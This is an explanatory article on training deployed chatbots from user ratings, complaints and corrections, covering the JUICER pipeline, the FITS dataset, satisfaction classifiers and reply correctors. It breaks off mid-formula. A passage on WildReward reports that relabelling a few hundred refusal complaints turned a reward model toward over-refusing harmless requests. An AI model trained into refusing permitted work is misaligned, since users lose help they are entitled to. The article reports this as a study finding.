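# Learning from user feedback in deployed chatbots: ratings, complaints and corrected replies

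## What users tell a deployed chatbot, and what can be done with it

Learning from user feedback improves a chatbot after its release by using its users' reactions as training material. Developers first train a chatbot on large collections of text and then, usually, on conversations that paid workers wrote or judged. Neither source reliably shows what the public will ask of the chatbot or where it will disappoint them. Conversations with the released chatbot do, and they contain many comments on its replies. Some are ratings, which users give by clicking a button, but more are remarks in ordinary language. The most fully worked-out method for using both is JUICER, which Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), mostly at Meta AI, describe in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*. The paper appeared in 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

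The running example is a chat about fruit. The user says that they like watermelons. The chatbot replies that it likes them too and asks whether the user has heard of Harry Styles, the pop singer. The user answers, "That's a quick topic change! Let's continue to talk about fruit, perhaps fruit drinks?" The user also clicks a thumbs-down. On a real service, most users would not click it, and the developer would have only the written complaint.

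Binary feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. Free-form feedback is the user's own description of what was wrong, usually in the next message. Users can also write the reply that the chatbot should have given, which researchers call a gold correction. Feedback is organic when it comes from people using the system for their own purposes rather than from paid annotators.

The thumbs-down shows only that the Harry Styles reply was bad. The complaint gives the reason (the change of subject) and, in this case, a hint of the remedy. A gold correction gives the full remedy, as text that a model can learn to imitate, but not the reason. Complaints vary widely in how informative they are. "You are talking nonsense!", another example from Shi and colleagues, is hardly more useful than a thumbs-down for writing a better reply. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback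 Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, built this variation into their experiments by generating three complaints about each faulty answer: one that only calls the answer wrong, one that identifies the problem, and one that explains how to fix it.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adopts a scheme with five categories of feedback. Four are negative: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and says how to correct it, or asks for information that the reply left out. The fifth is praise. Ordinary follow-up questions don't count as feedback. Much of the literature calls all five categories "implicit feedback" because the user pressed no button, but the term covers both stated judgements, such as writing that the answer is wrong, and behaviour that only suggests a judgement, such as rephrasing a question, closing the window or saying thank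 you.

Such implicit signals are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Someone who rephrases may be repairing their own vague wording, and someone who leaves may have found what they wanted or given up. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) instructs its feedback-reading model to treat sarcasm, hedging, silence, moving on without a word, and thanks for the effort rather than the result as unclear. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where an AI system comments on research papers and users could mark comments as resolved. This mark was an unreliable sign that the user had found the comment useful. Users resolved 41% of the comments they had voted down and only 24% of those they had voted up, apparently because some used the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with.

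An explicit complaint may reflect one user's preference rather than a fault in the reply. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the first recipe was still a reasonable answer to the original question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to judge whether complaints from real conversations would apply to every future user with the same question, and it judged that 47.9% would. A human annotator checked 165 of these judgments and agreed with 86.1%. Roughly half of the complaints therefore concerned what one person wanted. These may still help a chatbot adapt to that person, but they are poor training data for a model that serves everyone.

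### How rarely users rate

Meta AI opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons for each message. After a thumbs-down, users saw a short menu of reasons, and the chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) give early counts for about 24,000 messages. Adding up their categories shows that users rated 6.6% of messages from the smaller version of the model and 7.0% from the larger. Shi and colleagues, citing the same deployment, put the figure at 5 to 6%.

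*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports a lower rate in a much larger sample. Users rated about 4.5% of some 2.8 million BlenderBot 3 messages from August to November 2022. Only 31% of users ever gave a rating, and only 19% of conversations contained one. An average conversation had about twelve chatbot messages, so these figures imply an average of between two and three ratings in the conversations that had any.

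People at work seem to rate replies even less often. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which Nam and colleagues attribute to their having no motive to interrupt their work. The rate on the paper-review website falls in between, with votes on 690 of 27,587 comments (2.5%). These products differ too much for a ranking to mean much, but users rated fewer than one reply in ten on each of them.

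Poor design may be one reason users don't give more feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a joint project with eBay, surveyed 32 products that ask for feedback and found that the controls were often hard to find, unclearly worded and designed with little attention to what the user might gain. Better controls would presumably raise the feedback rate, but they would not remove selection bias. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) raises this problem about rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. People may be more likely to rate an exchange that went notably well or badly, so the rated conversations may not resemble the rest.

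Follow-up messages provide feedback on more replies than ratings do. When Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of developers' follow-up prompts, it found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the share with a rating. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. Developers can carry on without comment when they are satisfied, but have to say something to get a better answer when they are not. About three quarters of all turns were judged neutral, and roughly a sixth were opening prompts, which had no earlier reply to react to. A third of the conversations had only one prompt and so provided no feedback of this kind.

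### Four steps from complaint to retrained model

JUICER starts from conversations in which a few replies have ratings or gold corrections and most have neither. Shi and colleagues first train two auxiliary models on the labelled part. One, a satisfaction classifier, predicts whether the user found a reply good or bad. The other, a reply corrector, takes the conversation so far, a bad reply and the user's complaint, and writes a better reply.

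In the second step, the classifier labels every unrated reply as good or bad. In the third, the corrector rewrites the bad replies, whether a user or the classifier marked them as bad. In the fruit conversation, it would receive the Harry Styles reply and the request to go back to fruit drinks, and would produce something about watermelon juice. Finally, the researchers retrain the dialogue model, which talks to users, on the good replies and the rewritten ones. In one variant, they also train it to avoid the bad ones. The user who complained never sees the corrected reply, so only later conversations can benefit.

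Each step uses fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on a very large body of text is trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) so that its output becomes more like the examples. The dialogue model in these experiments was BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot with about 3 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026.

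Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the better-known way to train a model on human judgements. Usually, annotators compare several replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices to score replies, then trains the dialogue model to produce replies that score highly. A satisfaction classifier can serve as a reward model, so the two approaches overlap. JUICER, however, uses its classifier to label and select text, then fine-tunes the dialogue model on that text without reinforcement learning.

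Different models need different metrics, and the main one for the classifier is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good replies and its accuracy on bad ones. The averaging matters because good replies usually outnumber bad ones. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge BlenderBot 3's public conversations, and the crowdworkers considered 83% of its messages good. A classifier that called every message good would therefore be right 83% of the time without detecting any bad ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

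For the corrector and the dialogue model, Shi and colleagues compare the output with gold corrections in two ways. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a human-written reply, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). For a reply of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, given everything before it. A perplexity of 9 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens, and lower is better. F1 overlap looks instead at the words of the reply that the model actually generates. It combines precision P, the share of the generated words that also occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that the model reproduced:

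F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A ten-word reply that shares four words with an eight-word reference has a precision of 40%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of about 44%.

F1 scores in this research are low, mostly between 12 and 24 out of 100, because a good reply may share few words with the one a particular person wrote. A small rise in F1 is therefore weak evidence on its own. Crowdworkers also evaluated the dialogue models by talking to each one, marking every reply as good or bad and giving a final score out of five.

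### The FITS dataset and JUICER's 20%

Most of the numbers for JUICER are based on FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), a dataset that Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) describe in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. In it, paid crowdworkers stand in for the users of a deployed chatbot. They first wrote more than a thousand tasks a chatbot might help with, on subjects from healthy cooking to gravel driveways. Crowdworkers then chose a task and worked through it in conversation with a chatbot, which in most cases could search the web.

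The worker marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If it was not, the worker explained in writing what was wrong and chose the type of problem from a menu: the search query, the use of the search results, or something else about the reply as a whole. The worker then supplied a better query, the relevant passage from the results, or a better reply, depending on the problem. The dataset contains a gold correction only when the worker supplied a better reply.

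As the conversation continued, the chatbot had to use the worker's query or received the chosen passage as extra input. If the worker had written a whole new reply, the system skipped the chatbot and inserted the worker's text as the chatbot's next turn. This kept conversations from getting stuck, and independent judges found the task completed in 90.4% of them. So when a good reply follows a complaint in FITS, the chatbot did not necessarily recover by itself, because workers wrote some of those replies.

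Shi and colleagues used the first training portion of FITS, which has 38,523 chatbot replies, and hid most of the labels. They sampled 20% of the replies at random, kept the ratings and gold corrections for those, and treated the rest as unrated. The sample has 7,768 replies:

| What the worker indicated | Replies in the 20% sample |
|---|---|
| Good reply | 3,953 |
| Needed a better search query | 1,056 |
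| Needed better use of the search results | 1,383 |
| Needed a better overall reply (gold correction available) | 1,376 |

The 1,376 gold corrections cover only about 7% of the bad replies in that training portion. The written complaints were all kept, even in the unrated 80%, because they are part of the conversation. JUICER therefore works with many complaints but few ratings and gold corrections.

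Both parts of that description are more favorable than real deployment. A rating on one reply in five is about three times the rate in the early BlenderBot 3 counts and more than thirty times the rate at Google. Shi and colleagues varied the proportion only for a simpler baseline, which fine-tunes the dialogue model on gold corrections alone. That baseline did not depend heavily on the choice of 20%. Its validation perplexity was 9.5 with 5% of the labels, 9.1 with 20% and 8.8 with 50%, and its F1 showed no steady trend.

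The larger assumption is that users will complain as often as the FITS workers did. Those workers had instructions to explain each failure, and they sometimes wrote as people who knew how the system worked. When a chatbot answered a question about the risk factors for asthma with a definition of asthma, the worker told it to try a more specific query. An ordinary user might have asked again or left. About half of the replies in the sample were also bad, compared with the 17% that crowdworkers found in BlenderBot 3's public conversations, so FITS has far more failures to learn from. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real users will not always explain what went wrong, but they leave open how often they do. We can't work this out from the 7% of turns with a negative reaction at Google, because nobody counted the bad replies that developers let pass without comment.

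## Satisfaction classifiers: labelling the replies nobody rated

A satisfaction classifier learns from the few replies that users rated and then labels the rest. For each reply, it receives the conversation so far and the reply itself. In a second version it also receives the user's next message. The target y is 1 if the user found the reply good and 0 if not, and the classifier's output p is its estimate of the probability that y is 1. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss,

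L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

averaged over the rated replies. The loss is small when the classifier gives a high probability to the right label, and it grows steeply when the classifier is confident and wrong. The user disliked the Harry Styles reply, so y = 0. An output of 0.1 for that reply gives a loss of about 0.11, and an output of 0.9 gives about 2.3. After training, the classifier labels a reply as bad if p falls below a threshold, often 0.5. A higher threshold catches more bad replies but also flags more good ones by mistake.

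The version that uses the next message can't label the last reply in a conversation, because nobody answered it. It also can't score a reply that no user has seen, so JUICER has to leave out the next message when it later uses the classifier to rank possible corrections.

Satisfaction differs from sentiment, the emotional tone of a message. A user who writes that their dog has died is sad, but not about the chatbot's reply. Dissatisfied users may also show no emotion. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked ChatGPT for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and replied only "SHORTER". The user had marked the bio as unsatisfactory.

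The chatbot's own uncertainty is also a poor substitute. A chatbot can be confident when it is wrong, and it can be uncertain because several replies would be equally good. For example, if someone asks whether it likes seafood, either yes or no would be a fine answer.

### The self-feeding chatbot

The seafood example comes from *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the satisfaction task in this line of work. Earlier researchers had detected a virtual assistant's mistakes from users' responses, but had not used the results to improve the assistant. The paper's "self-feeding chatbot" estimated the user's satisfaction at every turn. When the estimate was above 0.5, the system saved the user's message as an example of good conversation to imitate. When it was below, the chatbot apologised, asked what it should have said instead, and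 saved the answer as a second kind of training material.

Crowdworkers provided the classifier's training data by chatting with an early version of the chatbot and rating each reply from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 counted as dissatisfied, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 counted as satisfied. The researchers discarded the 2s to separate the classes more cleanly, so the classifier wasn't trained on borderline replies, which any deployed chatbot will produce. They asked for ratings only at this stage, and afterwards the system relied on ordinary messages.

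They then compared the classifier with two other ways of detecting dissatisfaction. One was a set of hand-written text patterns for common complaints. The other flagged a reply as a probable mistake whenever the chatbot had low confidence in it. F1 here uses the same formula as F1 overlap but counts replies instead of words. Precision is the share of flagged replies that were bad, and recall is the share of bad replies that the method flagged.

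| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's uncertainty | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Hand-written patterns | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, 1,000 examples | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Classifier, 5,000 examples | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Classifier, 40,000 examples | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The 0.56 for uncertainty overstates how well the method works, because it came from flagging nearly every reply, which catches nearly all the bad ones but barely separates them from the good ones. When the researchers required at least half of the flags to be correct, the method found only 4% of the bad replies. The hand-written patterns were usually right when they matched, but they missed many complaints because people complain in far more ways than the patterns covered.

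The classifier beat both with only 1,000 training examples. Training it on 40,000 raised its precision from 0.84 to 0.96 but did not change its recall. It raised fewer false alarms and still missed about one bad reply in six. Perhaps some dissatisfied workers wrote nothing that showed their dissatisfaction, in which case more data of the same kind would not have helped the classifier find those replies.

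A classifier this small could outperform the chatbot's own confidence because recognising a mistake from the user's reaction is easier than avoiding the mistake. To avoid mistakes, a chatbot has to distinguish good replies from bad ones. A poor chatbot can't do this well, so its confidence in its own replies is also likely to be unreliable. The classifier can rely on the user's judgement instead, and only has to recognise the tone of an answer like "What are you talking about?"

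In *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020), Park, Yuan and colleagues at Amazon describe a system for the voice assistant Alexa that combined customers' feedback with the predictions of two models, one trained on such feedback and the other on annotators' judgements. The researchers considered direct feedback the best evidence of satisfaction, but Alexa could not collect it in every situation.

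### JUICER's classifier on FITS and on real users

JUICER's classifier has 311 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the dialogue model, and was first trained on Reddit discussions. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned one version with the user's next message and one without it, then tested both on FITS and on public conversations with BlenderBot 3. Neither version was trained on BlenderBot 3 conversations. The figures are balanced accuracies.

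| Test data | Conversation and reply only | With the user's next message |
|---|---|---|
| FITS, topics seen in training | 74.5% | 95.8% |
| FITS, new topics | 71.5% | 96.7% |
| Public BlenderBot 3 conversations | 56.6% | 59.7% |

On FITS, including the user's next message raises the classifier's accuracy by 21 percentage points on familiar topics and 25 on new ones. Without that message, the classifier loses some accuracy when the topic changes, presumably because judging an answer takes some knowledge of its subject, but with it there is no loss, because people phrase complaints in much the same way whatever the subject.

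The 95.8% figure is largely due to the design of FITS, however. Because Xu and colleagues had the workers explain every failure, the next message nearly gives the label, and the classifier only needs to tell complaints from other messages. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without such frequent complaints the classifier may not exceed 90% accuracy, which could affect the later steps.

The results from the public conversations support this. The advantage of the next message shrinks from 21 points to 3, and even that gain is uncertain because the test set has only 923 replies from 81 conversations. If 17% of the replies were bad, as in the larger sample of public conversations, the set contained only about 157 bad replies, and a balanced accuracy near 60% would have a standard error of roughly two points. Shi and colleagues emphasise a balanced version of F1, which rises more, from 64.8 to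 71.2, when they add the next message. But balanced accuracy has a clearer baseline because guessing scores 50%, so the 59.7% reached here is about ten points better than guessing.

Missing complaints can't fully explain the drop, because the version that never used the next message also fell, from 74.5% to 56.6%. The conversations also changed, since FITS workers were doing assigned tasks, while members of the public were talking to a different chatbot about whatever they liked. The public's reactions were also less useful. In Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages from this deployment to be off topic, nonsensical, rude or otherwise poor.

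The labels also came from different people. In FITS, the person talking to the chatbot decided whether a reply was good, while crowdworkers labelled the public conversations afterwards. A classifier could therefore predict users' own opinions well and still disagree with the crowdworkers. Training on rated replies from the deployment would probably recover some of the lost accuracy, so 59.7% is best taken as the accuracy of a classifier moved to a new setting without being adapted to it.

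### What a weak classifier does to 1,000 replies

The difference between 95% and 60% matters more than it may seem, because good replies outnumber bad ones. Suppose that a chatbot sends 1,000 replies and 170 of them are bad. Suppose also that the classifier is equally accurate on good and bad replies. If a is that accuracy and b is the share of replies that are bad, then the share of flagged replies that are really bad is

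precision = ab / ( ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) ).

The first product in the denominator counts the bad replies the classifier catches, and the second counts the good replies it flags by mistake.

| | 95% accuracy | 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies flagged, of 170 | 162 | 102 |
| Good replies flagged by mistake, of 830 | 42 | 332 |
| Share of flagged replies that are really bad | 80% | 24% |
| Share of unflagged replies that are really good | 99% | 88% |

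At 60% accuracy, three flags in four are wrong. The replies that the classifier labels as good are only slightly better than an unsorted sample, with 88% of them good compared with 83%. The problem is harder to see in FITS because about half of its replies are bad, so 58% of the same classifier's flags would be correct there.

Each false flag sends a good reply to the reply corrector, which is designed to fix bad replies using the complaints that follow them. The corrector writes a replacement even when the user's next message is something like "I also like watermelons". The replacement is at best another acceptable reply, but at worst it "repairs" a fault that was never there, and the dialogue model learns the repair. The original reply is also removed from the good examples, and the variant of JUICER that trains the model to avoid bad replies uses it as a bad example.

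As a check at this stage, JUICER skips a bad reply if the classifier rejects all 60 of the corrector's candidate replacements. On FITS, the classifier accepted at least one candidate for 16,893 of 16,989 bad replies, or 99.4% (the paper prints 99.96%). The check offers little protection against false flags, because it tests whether the new reply looks good, not whether the old one needed replacing.

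A developer can make the flags more reliable by lowering the threshold so that the classifier flags only the replies with the lowest scores. The classifier will then miss more bad replies, but a large service has more conversations than it needs. This works only if the classifier's most confident flags are also its most accurate, which a developer would need to check on rated replies from the same service.

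### Language models that label users' reactions

Since JUICER, researchers have increasingly used large language models for the labelling, which can follow written instructions and need few or no rated examples. *WildFeedback* (2024) used one to detect signs of satisfaction such as thanks, praise, and a user following the chatbot's suggestions. Among the signs of dissatisfaction, requests for revision made up 50% and factual errors 19%. The large share of revision requests makes the labels harder to interpret, since someone who asks for a second draft may be unhappy with the first or may just be doing the next part of the job.

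At Google, Nam and colleagues used the simplest version of this approach on the developers' prompts described earlier. They gave each follow-up prompt to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, with a general-purpose instruction to rate the prompt's sentiment on a five-point scale. Developers often paste in error messages, and the model tended to mistake these for anger, so the researchers added a second instruction to separate the developer's own words from the pasted text, then repeated the sentiment analysis on those words alone.

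Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 turns per category by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs in 75% of cases. Agreement was highest for negative turns, at 85%. The labels could barely be compared with the developers' own ratings, because only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a positive or negative sentiment label. In those turns, the two were clearly associated, with a correlation of roughly 0.5. This is encouraging but far too weak to treat them as interchangeable, and the comparison leaves out every turn that the model labelled neutral.

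In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these labelled datasets. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. They first had gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI, sort 10,000 follow-up messages, and it labelled 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers examined a sample and found that most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

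The model assigned each message in the full dataset to one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral or unclear, positive engagement, and clear satisfaction. Because praise was rare, Peng and colleagues relabelled some neutral messages as positive when a similar message nearby in the conversation expressed approval. This added about 12,300 positive examples. They also changed the labels of 572 replies in which the chatbot had rightly refused a harmful request and the user had complained about the refusal. After discarding the remaining neutral messages, they had about 186,000 labelled replies.

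The second repair affected about 0.3% of the dataset but greatly changed the resulting model. Peng and colleagues tested how often the model picked the better of two replies. The repair raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% when the better reply was a refusal, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% when the better reply was a helpful answer to a harmless request. A few hundred labels therefore moved the model from accepting too much to refusing too much, and a chatbot trained with either version would pick up that version's tendency.

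With four levels left, a yes-or-no classifier would waste information, so the researchers used ordinal regression. They numbered the levels from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction) and trained the model on three yes-or-no questions about each reply x: is its level y above 1, above 2, above 3? The loss is the cross-entropy from the start of this section, added up over the three questions. The final score is

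R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the reply scores 2.8. This method uses the order of the levels but does not assume they are equally spaced.

The language model used the user's next message to label each reply, and WildReward was then trained to predict those labels from only the reply and the conversation before it. It can therefore score a reply before any user has seen it, which makes it usable as a reward model. The larger of its two versions, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on a test built to penalise superficial judgements, against 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, an older and widely used test, it scored 86.0%, against 95.1% for the best conventional model. With the amount of data held fixed, models trained on data from ten times as many users were consistently better.

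These results show that the labels contain useful information about reply quality, but not that they match what users felt. Peng and colleagues checked 100 examples themselves and found little noise, but they had no user ratings to compare with. Their instructions also allowed gpt-oss-120b to settle unclear cases by judging the reply itself, so a high-quality reply could count as positive and a poor one as a rejection. Some of the dataset's user feedback labels may therefore reflect the model's judgement rather than the user's.

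Researchers also disagree about what it means when a user continues the conversation. The five-point scale in *BoRP* (2026) gives a 4 to a reply if the user asks a logical follow-up question or starts another task of the same kind, but Peng and colleagues told their model not to assume satisfaction from a follow-up question. Evidence from *ThoughtTrace* (2026) supports caution. It compares users' reactions to a language model's reply with what they wrote next, and most users extended the conversation whether their reaction was positive or negative.

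### Comparisons with users' own ratings

Much of the checking described so far compares the labels with the judgement of outsiders, who were crowdworkers for the BlenderBot 3 conversations and the researchers themselves at Google and for WildReward. But outsiders are not a reliable guide to what the user thought. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) compares annotators' ratings of conversations with the users' own ratings. The annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time but with the users only 61% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 among the annotators and 0.22 between annotators and users. Single replies may be easier to judge than the whole conversations rated here, but a classifier that imitated the annotators perfectly would still often be wrong about the users.

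Saito and colleagues tested how well a user's next message indicates dissatisfaction with the previous reply, using users' own judgements as the reference. They used 824 user messages from 107 English conversations with ChatGPT, in which the users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the messages followed such a reply. The researchers measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the share of a method's flags that are correct as it flags more messages. Random guessing would score about 17.8%, and a perfect method would score 100%.

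| Method | Reply only | Next message only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| BERT-small, fine-tuned | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.1, a large OpenAI model given only instructions, did only slightly better than chance. BERT-small, a much smaller model, did better after training on about 500 of the messages. Adding the chatbot's reply made GPT-5.1 worse. Saito and colleagues trace at least one of its errors to a harmless change of subject, which it treated as a sign of displeasure. For BERT-small, the next message was hardly more informative than the reply, in contrast to the 21-point gain on FITS.

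The test is small, with only about 44 dissatisfied messages in each test portion, and a newer language model or better instructions might improve the result. But the result fits JUICER's own figures, in which the next message is excellent evidence when users have to complain but weak evidence otherwise. Chatbots have also changed since the 2019 experiment, where replies were often nonsensical and drew open complaints. ChatGPT's failures more often involve length, emphasis or something left out, and users may respond to those by asking for the next thing they need.

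The wording of the question also affects the result. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) reports that a language model asked directly for overall satisfaction with a conversation was less accurate than always guessing the average. Asking it eight narrower questions and adjusting the answers to each human judge's habits gave about half the error of always guessing the average. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) likewise finds that GPT-4 estimated satisfaction relatively poorly without adaptation to the task, even when given three examples.

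Another improvement is to let the model skip unclear cases. *Learning through Discernment* does this with two calls to a language model. The first determines whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and the second produces a score only if it is. JUICER's classifier must label every reply as good or bad. Many follow-up messages are neutral, so forced labels will include many guesses, and a developer with millions of conversations loses little by discarding the unclear ones.

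Some of the remaining error comes from differences between users. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,474 replies that 90 Chinese users rated from 1 to 5 while planning trips, meals, gifts and courses of study. Language models judged each reply without the user's next message. General-purpose judges reached an F1 of only 0.17 to 0.30 at detecting dissatisfaction. A judge that also received a summary of how the same user rated replies in other tasks, including what separated that user's 3s from their 4s, reached 0.37.

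Wang and colleagues counted a rating of 3 as dissatisfied, whereas Hancock and colleagues counted it as satisfied, so a reply rated 3 would be a good example in one dataset and a bad one in the other. Developers who pool ratings from several sources have to decide which ratings count as satisfied before training, and the summaries in Wang's experiment suggest that the cutoff differs from user to user.

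## Reply correction: turning a bad reply and a complaint into a better one

Once a user or the satisfaction classifier has marked a reply as bad, JUICER needs a better one to train on. The reply corrector writes it from the conversation so far, the bad reply and the user's next message, which serves as the complaint. In training, its target is either a gold correction or the chatbot's next reply in the same conversation, if that next reply was good. For a target of N tokens, training reduces

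L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(cᵢ | conversation, bad reply, complaint, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁),

where cᵢ is the i-th token of the target. This loss is the logarithm of the perplexity defined earlier, so lowering one lowers the other.

The reply corrector works on saved conversations after they end. An apology during the conversation, like the ones BlenderBot 3 gave, may placate the user but doesn't provide a better reply to learn from. The self-feeding chatbot of Hancock and colleagues got better replies by asking dissatisfied users what it should have said, and it learned to predict their answers as a secondary training task. This required extra writing from users, whereas a reply corrector needs nothing from them beyond the complaint they already made.

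Other systems use no feedback from users. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) describes small models, trained on critiques and rewrites by GPT-4, that criticise a text and then rewrite it. Models can critique every reply inexpensively, but only for faults they can recognise. In *System-Level Natural Language Feedback*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report two case studies, one on search queries and one on dialogue, in which feedback written by people led to better-grounded rewrites than feedback written by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the size of the advantage may have changed.

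### Training the corrector

Shi and colleagues built their corrector by fine-tuning R2C2, a Meta language model with 3 billion parameters. Also training it on two other tasks, ordinary conversation and predicting the complaint from the conversation alone, improved the results. They tried fine-tuning BlenderBot 2, the model they wanted to improve, but that corrector's validation F1 was only 16.3, compared with 21.4 for the R2C2 version. It tended to continue the conversation instead of replacing the bad reply.

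The 20% sample of FITS contains only 1,376 gold corrections, so the researchers added self-correction pairs. Each pair consists of a bad reply and the chatbot's next reply, provided that a worker rated the next reply good or the classifier predicted it was good. If the chatbot had answered the complaint about Harry Styles with a good suggestion for watermelon juice, the corrector would learn to produce that suggestion in place of the Harry Styles reply.

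The table compares the corrector's output with gold corrections that it had not seen in training.

| Training data | Complaint in the input? | F1, familiar topics | F1, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,376 gold corrections | No | 15.1 | 16.5 |
| 1,376 gold corrections | Yes | 16.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, plus self-correction pairs | No | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| The same, plus self-correction pairs | Yes | 20.2 | 21.8 |
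| All 6,601 gold corrections | Yes | 21.8 | 22.3 |

On the validation set, self-correction pairs raised F1 from 17.10 to 21.41, compared with 23.39 when all the gold corrections were used. The pairs made a larger difference than the complaint. With them in the training data, removing the complaint lowered F1 by 1.8 points on familiar topics (from 20.20 to 18.36) and by 2.8 on new ones. The corrector could therefore reach about nine tenths of its F1 without the complaint, using the conversation, the bad reply and search results. Because F1 counts shared words, the quality of the replies may not have fallen by the same proportion.

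The complaint may also improve scores partly because it shares wording with the gold correction. In FITS, the same worker wrote both, often one straight after the other, so a corrector that copies a phrase from the complaint will sometimes match the gold correction for that reason alone. The scores also cover only faults for which a worker wrote a whole new reply, about 36% of the bad replies in the test set for familiar topics. Faults in the search query or in the use of the search results had no gold correction.

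A corrector with a higher F1 doesn't always produce better training material. Shi and colleagues built a version of their corrector with DIRECTOR, a method that also learns from bad replies which words to avoid. People often correct a bad reply by editing it, and 28.4% of the tokens in bad replies also appeared in the gold corrections. The researchers therefore changed DIRECTOR to stop it penalising those shared tokens, and the corrector's validation F1 rose from 21.4 to 23.0. But when they retrained the dialogue model on the new corrections, its F1 rose only from 16.7 to 16.8 and its perplexity got slightly worse, from 8.5 to 8.8. They acknowledge that they are assuming a better corrector leads to a better dialogue model.

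### Human help in the "self-corrections"

Shi and colleagues interpret a good reply after a bad one as a sign that the chatbot corrected itself. In FITS, however, the chatbot had the worker's help after each bad reply. The counts that Xu and colleagues give for the first training portion show how common each kind of help was:

| Help with the chatbot's next turn | Bad replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
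| The worker's search query | 5,179 | 28% |
| A passage the worker chose | 6,875 | 37% |
| The worker's own reply, copied in | 6,601 | 35% |

About a third of the possible self-corrections were therefore copies of gold corrections. The JUICER paper mentions the copying in its appendix but describes no step that removed the copied replies from the self-correction pairs. If they stayed in, the corrector could have trained on up to 5,225 of the gold corrections that the experiment was meant to withhold, nearly four times the number it was supposed to have. The true number would be somewhat lower, because some conversations ended before another turn and the classifier may have rejected some copied replies.

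This would help explain why the self-correction pairs worked so well. On familiar topics, they closed 71% of the gap to the corrector trained on all the gold corrections, and on new topics they closed 89%. Text written by workers is also the kind that scores well on F1. The gain of about four points is therefore an unreliable measure of how useful a chatbot's own recoveries are. A fair test would leave out every inserted reply, and a stricter one would use conversations in which nobody helped the chatbot.

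Unaided recoveries may be much rarer. In one of the public BlenderBot 3 conversations that Shi and colleagues print, the user suggests that the chatbot say good night or wish them sweet dreams. The chatbot thanks the user for the feedback. When the user then says good night, it answers that it has been trying to get into science fiction but can't find a good book. The conversation contains two clear complaints, and the chatbot never corrects itself. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the corrector, so it can't show how often chatbots fail to recover, but it does show that a chatbot can receive a usable complaint and still reply badly.

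### Choosing among 60 candidates

For every bad reply, the trained corrector generates 60 candidate replacements. The satisfaction classifier scores each one as a reply to the original conversation, and JUICER keeps the candidate with the highest probability of being good.

The classifier has less information about newly generated candidates, because no user has reacted to them. Shi and colleagues do not state which version of the classifier ranked the candidates, but it was presumably the less accurate one, which doesn't use the user's next message.

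With so many candidates, a moderately accurate classifier will nearly always accept something. Suppose that it wrongly accepts one bad candidate in four, roughly what that version's balanced accuracy of 74.5% on familiar topics implies. If all k candidates are bad and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

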